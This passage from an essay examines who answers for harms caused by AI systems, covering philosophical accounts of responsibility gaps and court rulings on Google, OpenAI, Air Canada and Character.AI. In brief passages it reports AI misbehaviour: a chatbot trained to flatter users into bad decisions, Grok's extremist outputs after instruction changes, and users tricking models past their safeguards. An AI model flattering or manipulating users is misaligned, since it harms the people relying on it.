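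Zimmerman's strict view of ignorance is the most serious threat to this account. An engineer who has never heard of redlining might leave the postcode in without a thought. She never knowingly did anything wrong, so it may seem unfair to blame her. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) contrasts Zimmerman with George Sher, who thinks people can be to blame for ignorance that comes from their own beliefs, desires and dispositions. If the engineer never wondered about the applicants because she doesn't care what happens to them, her ignorance reflects badly on her. Sher's reply is less convincing if she cares but nobody ever taught her about redlining. It then makes more sense to ask why the bank gave the job to somebody without the training, and why nobody checked her work.

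### Owing an answer without being at fault

If careful people cause a harm, such as a false alarm for a healthy patient, no one is responsible for it under an account based on carelessness. Kiener proposes what he calls strict moral answerability. A person owes an answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm, even if they weren't at fault.

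Kiener's model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, by bad luck, hits and kills a child. The driver would insult the child's family if he called the death bad luck and walked away. Kiener builds on John Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't disappear when somebody fails to act on it. Parents who had good reason to take their children to the beach today, and didn't, now have reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. Similarly, once the driver has hit the child, his duty to guard against such accidents requires the next best thing, which includes explaining himself to the parents. He may need to say only that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control.

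The duties of people who work on AI also concern types of harm, such as a car hitting a pedestrian or a hiring program discriminating. The makers of the cancer program therefore owe the healthy patient an answer, and they have a good one. If Ana would have repaid her loan, the bank owes her an answer too, even if it was careful. So it matters less how precisely a developer could foresee an output.

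Too many people end up owing answers. For a single crash of a self-driving car, Kiener lists engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and users. Victims can't realistically question them all, but picking out a few would be arbitrary. Kiener accepts this and calls it "responsibility abundance". Part of his solution is that a suitable person can volunteer, and others can then fairly hold that person answerable. This works only if somebody volunteers, and a company that expects a lawsuit has good reasons not to. A rule that names the answerable person in advance would be more dependable.

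### Designing people out of a decision

Suppose a software company offers the bank two versions of its network. In one, a branch employee sees the score next to the applicant's records and can overrule it. In the other, refusal letters go out automatically, and no employee can see the score or change the decision. Martin (2017) argues in *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms* that a company that designs an algorithm to keep people from taking responsibility is accountable for the algorithm's ethical consequences. On this view, the software company is accountable for the refusals in the second version.

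Martin argues that designing an algorithm includes deciding what people and software each do in making a decision. The company doesn't need to have foreseen a particular refusal to be responsible for it. Its responsibility also doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the network's weights, because the division of work is visible from outside.

The software company could object that the bank knew what it was buying and saved on wages. That makes the bank responsible too, but the company is still responsible for its own choice. Cases where leaving people out is safer are harder. Drivers have no say in when an airbag inflates, and it would be useless if they did. A defender of Martin can reply that holding a designer accountable need not mean criticizing the design. Airbag makers have to answer for when their airbags inflate because drivers can't control it, even though drivers are better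 off that way.

### Taking responsibility without blame

Bechtel compared designers to careful parents to excuse them, but Goetze uses the comparison for almost the opposite purpose. In Goetze's example, a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents didn't do it, but everyone expects them to apologise, make sure the cousin is unharmed and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger might, they would have misunderstood something about being parents.

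Goetze calls this relation "moral entanglement", which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and the behaviour of someone or something else begins. Computing professionals are entangled with a trained network because they choose its data, create its reward function and judge when training is complete. If the network causes harm, they should take on some of the duties of a person at fault, even if none of them is to blame. They might apologise, explain what happened, offer compensation or change the system. If the system is a weapon, Goetze suggests they might even drop their military contracts.

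However, Goetze also holds that these duties are stronger when the connection is more important to a person's identity. An engineer who loves her work would then owe Ana more than a colleague who does it only for the salary, even if they made every decision together. That can't be right, since indifference to one's work shouldn't reduce what one owes to the people it harms. A better argument available to Goetze is that computing professionals are in the best position to anticipate harm and correct it. This applies equally to both engineers, but often even more to their employer, since an engineer can apologise to Ana but can't give her a loan.

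### Does an answer close the gap?

Matthias could say that Kiener and Goetze have missed his point, because an apology from people who did nothing wrong doesn't make it fair to blame them.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace such disputes to an older one about what makes a person responsible. Some philosophers think it depends on facts about the person, such as control and knowledge. Others, following Peter Strawson, think people are responsible because others hold them responsible, through attitudes such as resentment. Oimann and Tollon found no author who holds the second view and believes in responsibility gaps. That makes sense, because a gap exists only if people want to hold somebody responsible and the facts don't justify it.

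Kiener replies that the absence of a responsible person is a gap only if someone needs to be responsible. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but nobody calls that a gap, because no one needs to be. He doubts that people who had a fair and workable way to demand answers would also need to blame someone, unless the answers revealed a fault. In his 2022 essay, he had asked whether people ought to satisfy their wish to blame someone or overcome it. Like Duff, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) defends the view that blame should follow only an inadequate answer.

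In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) defend the need for blame. They imagine Herbert, a personnel manager whose company uses software to rank job applicants. If Herbert risks blame for a bad decision, he has a reason to think carefully before following the ranking. Having to answer for the decision also gives him some incentive, but probably a weaker one if "we did our best" is enough of an answer.

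So answerability is a different question from the one Matthias raised, and it doesn't show that anybody was at fault when everyone took care. But it may be the better question for Ana, because she can't know whether anyone is to blame until the bank has explained what it did. That leaves the harms for which everyone has a good answer, and it isn't obvious that somebody must be to blame for them.

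Answers are of little use if nobody can check them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The forum, which might be a regulator or an oversight committee, first has to find the right actor. It can then question the actor, judge the answers and perhaps impose a penalty.

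### Many hands

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems, and Cooper and colleagues apply them to machine learning. One is treating errors as inevitable "bugs". If a program for detecting skin cancer is right 94% of the time, its developer can truthfully describe every mistake as one of the expected 6%, but somebody decided that 94% was good enough. Another is using the computer as a scapegoat, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. A third is that companies claim ownership of software while using their terms of service to deny responsibility for it.

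Nissenbaum's "many hands" barrier is the difficulty of finding out who is to blame when many people contributed to a harm. One group may define the task and collect the data, another may train the network, and a third may monitor it in use. Any of them may rely on a model that another company trained for general purposes. Cooper and colleagues think it is technically possible to trace harms through such a chain. The retraining experiments on labels and training text support this view, at least where somebody can change one choice and compare the results.

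One way to divide the work of answering is by who chose what. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the philosopher Heinrichs suggests that a data scientist might be accountable for an underlying bias but not for the whole output. The same idea can be extended to everyone involved in a language model:

| Who | What they usually choose | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
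| Data compilers | Whose records or texts to include | Gaps and errors they could have found, and whether they warned others |
| Paid raters | Single ratings, within their instructions | Honest and careful ratings |
| Developer of the base model | Training text, objective, tests, terms of release | Behaviour that appears in many different uses |
| Whoever trains it further | New examples and ratings | Changes from how the base model behaved |
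| Deployer | The task, written instructions, human checks | Whether the system suits the task and the people it affects |
| User | The request, and what to do with the output | Misuse, and trusting output they had reason to doubt |

The last column divides up the explanations, not the responsibility. Kiener agrees with Zimmerman that adding another responsible person does not make the others less responsible. He imagines a self-driving car whose software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. The owner has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car crashes, though neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused it. Both the engineer and the owner owe the victims an answer, and neither can refuse by pointing to the other. Payments to the victims have to total their loss, but there is no fixed total of explanation to divide between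 the engineer and the owner.

### A rater and a stranger

Suppose a company pays people to compare chatbot answers and tells them to prefer the one a user would enjoy more. A rater follows the instruction, and the finished chatbot flatters people into bad decisions. She contributed to the result, though removing her ratings would probably have made no noticeable difference. Kiener doesn't think a tiny contribution excuses anyone. The rater's better defence is that her duty was to rate honestly. She didn't write the instruction, may not have known what the ratings were for and couldn't see how the company would combine them, so the company has to answer for the flattery.

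A rater would be responsible for more if she had clicked at random, or if the harm had been obvious from the instruction itself. For example, if her employer asked her to reward the clearest advice on poisoning someone, having followed the guidelines would not be a sufficient defense.

The second case concerns an open-weight model, whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download and change. A stranger trains it further on insecure code, and it starts giving users dangerous advice. The stranger bears the most responsibility, having chosen the examples and deployed the model. The original developer might also argue that someone else's act broke the causal chain between the release and the harm, a defence lawyers call *novus actus interveniens*. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* discusses this defence for cases where users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, and would allow it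 only when the trick is sophisticated. By that standard, the defence is weak here, because further training is an ordinary use of an open-weight model and its effects on behaviour are well documented.

The developer could also say that the stranger would otherwise have used one of ten similar models, but Kiener distinguishes people who actually cause a harm from those who would have caused it if someone else hadn't done so first. The developers of the other models are only possible causes and don't have to answer for the harm, but the developer of the model the stranger used did contribute to it. That developer has to answer only for its own choices. It should be able to say why it published the weights, whether it tested how the model behaves after further training, and whether it removed dangerous material from the training text. The last question is fair because the filtered models in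 O'Brien and colleagues' experiment resisted a good deal of retraining.

### Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to public posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's written instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the instructions, monitor Grok around the clock and stop employees from changing the instructions without review.

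In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said that an update had reactivated outdated instructions for 16 hours. The instructions included directions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

If xAI's explanations are right, the cause was written in plain English, and nobody needed to interpret the model's weights to find it. xAI had also trained the model, written its instructions and put it on X, so tracing the fault from the weights to the instructions only moves it to another part of the same company. An employee may be to blame for the change in May, but xAI is responsible for a process that let someone change a public chatbot without review. It has less excuse for what happened in July, because it had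 promised better checks two months earlier.

xAI's explanation for July is also incomplete. The instructions it quoted do not mention Hitler, and another model might have obeyed them by merely being rude. Grok's output probably depended on its training as well as on the instructions. To find out how much each contributed, xAI could give the same instructions to other models and compare the replies. Users who baited Grok with extremist posts are responsible for those posts, but xAI chose to let Grok reply to whatever people wrote.

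### Two minutes for each file

The bank might try to satisfy Martin by having an employee approve every refusal. Suppose she gets 240 files in an eight-hour day and needs fifteen minutes to check each one properly. She could check 32 and would have to approve the rest unread. If the network wrongly refused 12 of the 240 applicants, checking 32 files at random would catch between one and two of the mistakes on average, and the bank could point to her signature when the other wrongly refused applicants complained.

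The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an employee who absorbs blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *No One to Blame* (2026) uses the term "nominal responsibility" when someone is responsible on paper but lacks the authority to intervene.

Even a reviewer with authority may not know what she is approving. In Baum and colleagues' example, the software ranks April, a Black woman, last, perhaps because of her race or sex. If Herbert follows the ranking without being able to know why she came last, he may be responsible for rejecting her but not for discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues therefore want such software to give reasons for its recommendations. That would help only if the reasons were accurate and Herbert had time to weigh them.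 The bank's reviewer would need time, reasons and the power to overrule the network. If the bank withholds any of these, its design prevents her from really making the decision, even though her name is on the form. If she could safely have told someone that the job was impossible, she may still have to explain why she didn't, but the managers who set the workload have far more to answer for.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports an experiment in which people held a human more responsible for a bad outcome when the human's partner was an AI than when the partner was another person.

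### Whom the public blames

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had people in Britain and the United States read about an imaginary theft from bank accounts and rate the blame from 0 to 100. Different groups read different versions.

| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells an AI to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
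| A user asks an AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| An AI asks a human to make money, and the human decides to hack | 94 | about 25 |

Participants blamed whoever decided to hack, but they blamed a human more than an AI for that decision. In another version, where the developer had skipped the safety tests, they gave the developer a large part in causing the theft and lowered their ratings of the user, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

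Describing the AI as separate parts had a similar effect. Blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28 when the story described the AI as a language model plus a tool that carried out its plans, although the user had done the same thing. A company could therefore reduce the blame on the people involved just by describing its system as a collection of components.

Nguyen and colleagues studied how people redistribute blame when they can't assign any to the AI. Their 199 American participants each judged two imaginary accidents and divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. Of the 190 people who passed the attention checks in both cases, 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide it again. Three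 participants who had first given the same percentages as each other in a case about a leaked manuscript gave very different ones the second time.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all three people | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Second round, first person | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second round, second person | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second round, third person | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

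The first person moved the AI's whole share to the company that deployed it. The second scaled up the three remaining shares in proportion. The third more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's. In 73% of the 97 judgments that had put some fault on the AI, at least part of that fault moved to the victim or the user. In 27%, the victim or the user ended up with a larger share than proportional scaling would have given them.

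Everyone lost the option of blaming the AI in the second round, so some of the shift may come from people changing their minds. But the accidents were the same in both rounds, and the third person had learned nothing new about what the victim did, only that the AI could no longer be given a share of the blame.

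## How courts and statutes treat the defence that the system learned it by itself

In January 2026, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" when people typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop. If they accepted, they got an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model and shown above the ordinary search results. According to the summary, the shop was indeed known for dubious practices, lured customers into subscriptions and often changed its name. The model had mixed up the publisher with other companies. The first source linked in the summary was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

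Nobody at Google had written these sentences. The publisher and a subsidiary complained by letter on 2 February and then through Google's online form. A similar text appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. The companies went to court, and on 28 May 2026 LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts, ordered Google to stop making most of these claims, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach. The order is an interim injunction, which gives quick protection before any full trial, and it awards no damages.

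### What Google argued

Google argued that it only displayed other people's information automatically, so the statements were not its own. German courts have long treated search engines as indirect contributors to unlawful content, which have to act only once somebody points out an obvious violation. Google wanted the same treatment for its overviews. It added that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. It also said that a machine-learning revision had already removed the text, so there was no risk of repetition.

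The court rejected these arguments. Unlike a list of links, which points to what others have written, the overview answered the question in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings and gave advice. Most importantly, it connected the publisher with companies when none of the linked pages did. The court attributed the result to Google because Google had introduced the system and nobody else could influence its algorithms. People who publish a false statement are usually liable for it even if readers could have looked up the truth.

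Two features of machine learning that might have helped Google counted against it. The overview's text had changed by itself, so the court couldn't rule out that the old claims would come back. The court also gave the overview's opinions less weight because they came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction, although German law protects even harsh and unfounded opinions.

The court relied on Google's control over the system. Matthias could accept that Google had this control, but he would deny that it controlled the particular sentence about the publisher. This type of injunction does not require fault, so the court did not have to decide whether Google deserved blame for that sentence. Similarly, a landowner can have a duty to deal with a tree that is about to fall on a neighbour's house, even if he looked after the tree carefully.

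The court also thought Google could check an overview without reading the model's weights, by comparing it with the pages it draws on. This may be difficult in practice. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the startup Oumi, in which 91% of the overviews were correct but the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct ones. A strict comparison would therefore have flagged about half of all the overviews despite their being correct. Google could link to better sources or show fewer overviews, but either would change the product. The court noted that Google had not shown that liability would make AI in search impossible.

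The court left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publisher had complained twice. The ruling therefore does not fully support the conclusion in Vetrugno (2026), *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, that companies must now answer for whatever their generative systems tell the public. According to Foo (2026), *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, Google said in June that it would appeal and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors".

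### A different answer in Berlin

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a case brought by the owner of several perfume brands. The owner objected that Google's AI answers named cheaper imitations and linked to their sellers. The judgment of LG Berlin II (2026) describes the answers as newly generated each time and therefore not reliably repeatable. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* reports that the court saw the answers as a "new search result format", and Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* adds that the court saw Google as merely providing the technical framework.

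The Berlin and Munich rulings conflict less than they appear to. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's comparison, explains that the Berlin court had to decide whether Google, which doesn't sell perfume, had used the trademarks in its own advertising. The answers in the Berlin case also stayed close to the search results, whereas the overview in the Munich case added accusations that appeared in none of them. A court could consistently hold Google liable for the invented accusations but not for an accurate list of perfume sellers.

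Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach, partly because companies that are liable for every generated sentence might suppress too much. That risk is real, but the Munich court identified a problem with narrower liability. The publisher couldn't sue the websites, because they had never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to correct a false claim that takes some research to disprove.

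Vetrugno reports two other German rulings. A Hamburg court applied personality rights law to a chatbot's fabrication, and a court in Hamm based a similar liability on unfair competition law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the question for the whole country.

### The airline that blamed its chatbot

Air Canada used an extreme version of this defence in a small claim that a Canadian tribunal decided in 2024. Its website chatbot had told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, although the airline's rules did not allow this. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) recounts that the airline argued the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal held the airline responsible for all information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page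 or the chatbot.

The tribunal found Air Canada at fault because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to compensate Moffatt for negligent misrepresentation.

Schneier argues that a company is responsible for false summaries by human writers, so excusing it when software writes them would reward it for replacing the writers. This is a good argument against a special excuse for AI, but it doesn't determine how strict the ordinary rule should be, since a company isn't always liable for what its employees say.

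### Whether a network contains a song

Unreadable weights are a more direct problem in copyright law, because a court may have to decide whether a network contains a copy of a song when nobody can find the lyrics in it.

GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, all of which had been in the training data. With web search switched off, GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, and received altered but recognisable versions.

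OpenAI replied that its models store no particular training text. It said their weights reflect patterns learned from all of the data, which the models use to produce a likely sequence of words. It added that the operator doesn't know in advance what a model will write, that the user's request always shapes the answer, and that GEMA had provoked these answers by trying its prompts repeatedly.

On 11 November 2025 the court ruled mostly for GEMA, in a judgment that appears in the official Bavarian collection as LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). It held that a work can be fixed in a model even if it is broken up among the weights and nobody can point to a separate file that holds it. The court required only that the work be physically present and that people can make it perceptible with technical help. It decided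 what the network contained while acknowledging that researchers don't fully understand what each layer of such a network does.

The court inferred the copy from the outputs. Suppose a verse has 50 words. If the model gives each correct next word a probability of 99%, it will reproduce the whole verse about 60% of the time:

```
0.99^50 = 0.61
0.50^50 = 0.0000000000000009
```

If a system gave each correct word a probability of only 50%, the chance of it reproducing a long passage from its training data would be less than one in a quadrillion. So when a simple question brings out such a passage, coincidence is not a serious explanation.

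A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided a similar question the other way. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, which had trained its Stable Diffusion model partly on Getty's photographs. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It still argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that intangible things, such as software, can be infringing copies, but she held that a model which does not store the pictures, and never has, is not a copy of them, even if making it involved copying them elsewhere.

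The courts applied different statutes to different evidence. In Munich, GEMA could show lyrics coming out of the model, while in London, Getty did not argue that the weights contained its photographs. Neither ruling establishes that all networks contain their training data or that none do. Whether a network has memorised a particular work is a factual question that people can test without interpreting the network's weights.

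The Munich court also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics that ChatGPT produced, because OpenAI controlled the act that infringed copyright. A user who provokes an infringing answer may take over that control, but a user who simply asks for the words of a song does not. The London judge reasoned similarly about trade marks. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with Getty's watermark, and she held Stability responsible because it, not the user, controlled the training pictures.

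This reasoning is close to the argument from design choices. Both companies could have filtered their data, and a person who types a short request has no say in what that data contains. The Munich exception for provoked answers is sensible too, since a user who spends hours prompting a model to get an infringing output contributes a good deal to the result. But the distinction will be hard to apply to requests between these two cases.

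OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court. In December 2025, the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy.

### The defence that California abolished

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, explicitly bars this defence. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

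The law doesn't create a new right to sue, so an injured person still has to prove negligence, a defective product or whatever else the claim requires. Defendants can still raise every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

If a warehouse robot that keeps learning in use runs over a worker's foot in Los Angeles, the manufacturer can't defend itself just by saying that the robot learned the manoeuvre by itself. It can still argue that another company's faulty sensor caused the accident, that the warehouse had switched off the speed limit, or that no careful manufacturer could have expected such a manoeuvre.

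In philosophical terms, the law rules out one way of denying control but doesn't change the knowledge condition, so some of the old defence may return. A manufacturer that can't say "the robot did it by itself" may say "nobody could have foreseen what it would learn", and rely on much the same evidence. The second argument is still better for the injured worker, whose lawyers can answer it by showing which tests the manufacturer could have run. Showing this wouldn't answer the claim that the robot acted by itself, which would remain true however little the manufacturer had tested.

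### Products that keep learning after sale

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without requiring proof that they were careless. The new version expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

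The directive addresses cases very like that of Matthias's robot dog, which taught itself to gallop and ran into a child. Suppose a company sells such a robot in 2027 and it breaks a child's arm. The family has to show that the robot was defective, that the child was injured and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, the court must consider how the product's ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety. The directive's preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

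Under the directive, a manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory if the defect comes from software or updates, or from a lack of necessary safety updates, while the product is still under the manufacturer's control. Companies that keep updating their products over the internet usually have that control. Anyone else who substantially modifies the product can become liable as its manufacturer, which could include a business that retrains a model it bought.

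The family could hardly prove a defect by examining the robot's weights, so the directive makes proof easier in several ways:

- If the family presents enough facts to make its claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
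- If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because the technology is so complex, the family only has to show that a defect is likely, and the court then presumes it. The same applies to the causal link.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption, but it needs evidence to do so, which makes the system's opacity partly its problem. Under the old rules, an injured person who couldn't explain the machine would often have lost.

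A manufacturer can still escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. A company can't rely on its own ignorance if the defect was discoverable. For example, the first firm to release a chatbot fine-tuned on insecure code might have had this defence for the chatbot's bizarre behaviour, but a firm that did the same today would have much less chance.

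The directive doesn't help Ana. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. Neither a refused loan nor the meeting that Matthias's executive missed would count.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the system's output. The claimant would not have had to trace the company's carelessness through the network's weights. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Each country's own law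 therefore still governs such claims.

### Chatbots as defective products

In the United States, product liability comes mostly from state law, and judges have had to decide whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on the company's app, Character.AI. Garcia alleged that the company had designed the app to seem human and to keep children attached to it, without adequate protection for minors.

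In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. She held that the app was a product for Garcia's claims about design defects, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US constitution. A judge at that point in a lawsuit assumes the allegations are true, so she did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the boy's death. The company and Google, another defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury will decide those questions in her case.

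The judge's distinction suits deep learning. People decided whether the app would check a user's age and what it would do when a child mentioned suicide, but nobody at the company wrote the sentences that the boy read, and a lawyer would struggle to find their origin in the weights. A claim about those decisions can succeed even if nobody could have predicted any particular reply.

In many American states, a claimant also has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. This is nearly the same as asking whether a careful company would have designed the product differently, so liability for a bad design is less strict than its reputation suggests. It also means that the claimant's lawyers must prove the second premise of the argument from design choices, that people could have chosen otherwise.

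Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted over 20 pending lawsuits against OpenAI as of June 2026, and reported that courts have rejected attempts by chatbot companies to rely on Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and seeks to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The number of lawsuits is not evidence that any of these allegations is true.

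Some politicians also want new laws. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would allow product liability claims against AI developers under federal law. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties are also pushing for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse, partly to give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Florida's attorney general wants a law with heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring for companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes.

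### Hiring software and discrimination without intent

In the American case closest to Ana's, Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday. He was turned down every time, once less than an hour after applying in the middle of the night. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

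Workday argued that it was not an employer and that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed Mobley to sue Workday as an agent of those employers, because he had plausibly alleged that they delegated part of their hiring to its software. She thought that treating software differently from a human recruiter could seriously weaken the law against discrimination. But she dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither order establishes that the software discriminates.

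The surviving claims rest on disparate impact, the rule that a seemingly neutral practice can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a considerable disadvantage, even if nobody intended it to. In a case about race, the employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.

If the bank in the loan example used the same network to choose employees, its rejection of 46% of minority applicants and 17% of the others would be strong initial evidence for a discrimination claim. The applicants would not need to find a hidden variable for ethnicity, and the bank could not win just by showing that its network had none. It would have to justify using postcodes by showing that they measured something relevant to the work. The lack of a readable rule therefore matters much more to a claim of intentional discrimination than to a claim like this one.

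### Paying without being to blame

The rules differ in whether they require fault and in what remains of the defence that the system learned its behaviour by itself:

| Rule | Must the defendant be at fault? | What remains of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| German injunction against a false statement | No | Almost nothing, and the risk of a repeat can count against the defendant |
| German damages for a false statement or a copyright infringement | Yes, at least negligence | Evidence that the defendant took proper care |
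| Negligence, as in the Air Canada case | Yes | Evidence of care, or that nobody could have foreseen the harm |
| California's AB 316 | Depends on the underlying claim | Foreseeability and other causes, but not autonomy itself |
| EU product liability | No, but the product must be defective | Evidence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |
| American design defect | Formally no, but often a safer design must have been available | Evidence that no reasonable alternative existed |
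| Disparate impact | No intent needed | A justification for the practice |

The two Munich cases differ on this distinction. Google only has to stop making the claims, while OpenAI also has to compensate the rights holders. German copyright law allows damages only for intent or negligence, so the order against OpenAI involves a judgment about how the company behaved.

These laws and rulings are strong evidence against Matthias on liability, but they don't refute his moral argument, because legislators have reasons unrelated to blame for making a company pay. The company profits from the product, can insure itself and can spread the cost over all its customers, while an injured child's family can do none of this. Those reasons also apply to a company that took every precaution. If the maker of the robot dog tested it for years and the dog still broke a child's arm in a way that careful testing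 would probably have missed, the company may have to pay even though its engineers weren't careless.

A company can also be to blame and owe nothing. The bank that never counted its refusals in North might escape liability because an applicant can't afford a lawyer or because no statute covers the loss, but its neglect would be no more excusable. A settlement doesn't show whether a company was to blame either, since it may have paid only because a trial would cost more.

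Court records can still help people judge blame. The Munich court did not need to find Google careless to grant the injunction, but according to its judgment, the publisher complained twice and Google still did not compare the overview with its sources. That failure is a better argument that Google was at fault than the injunction is.
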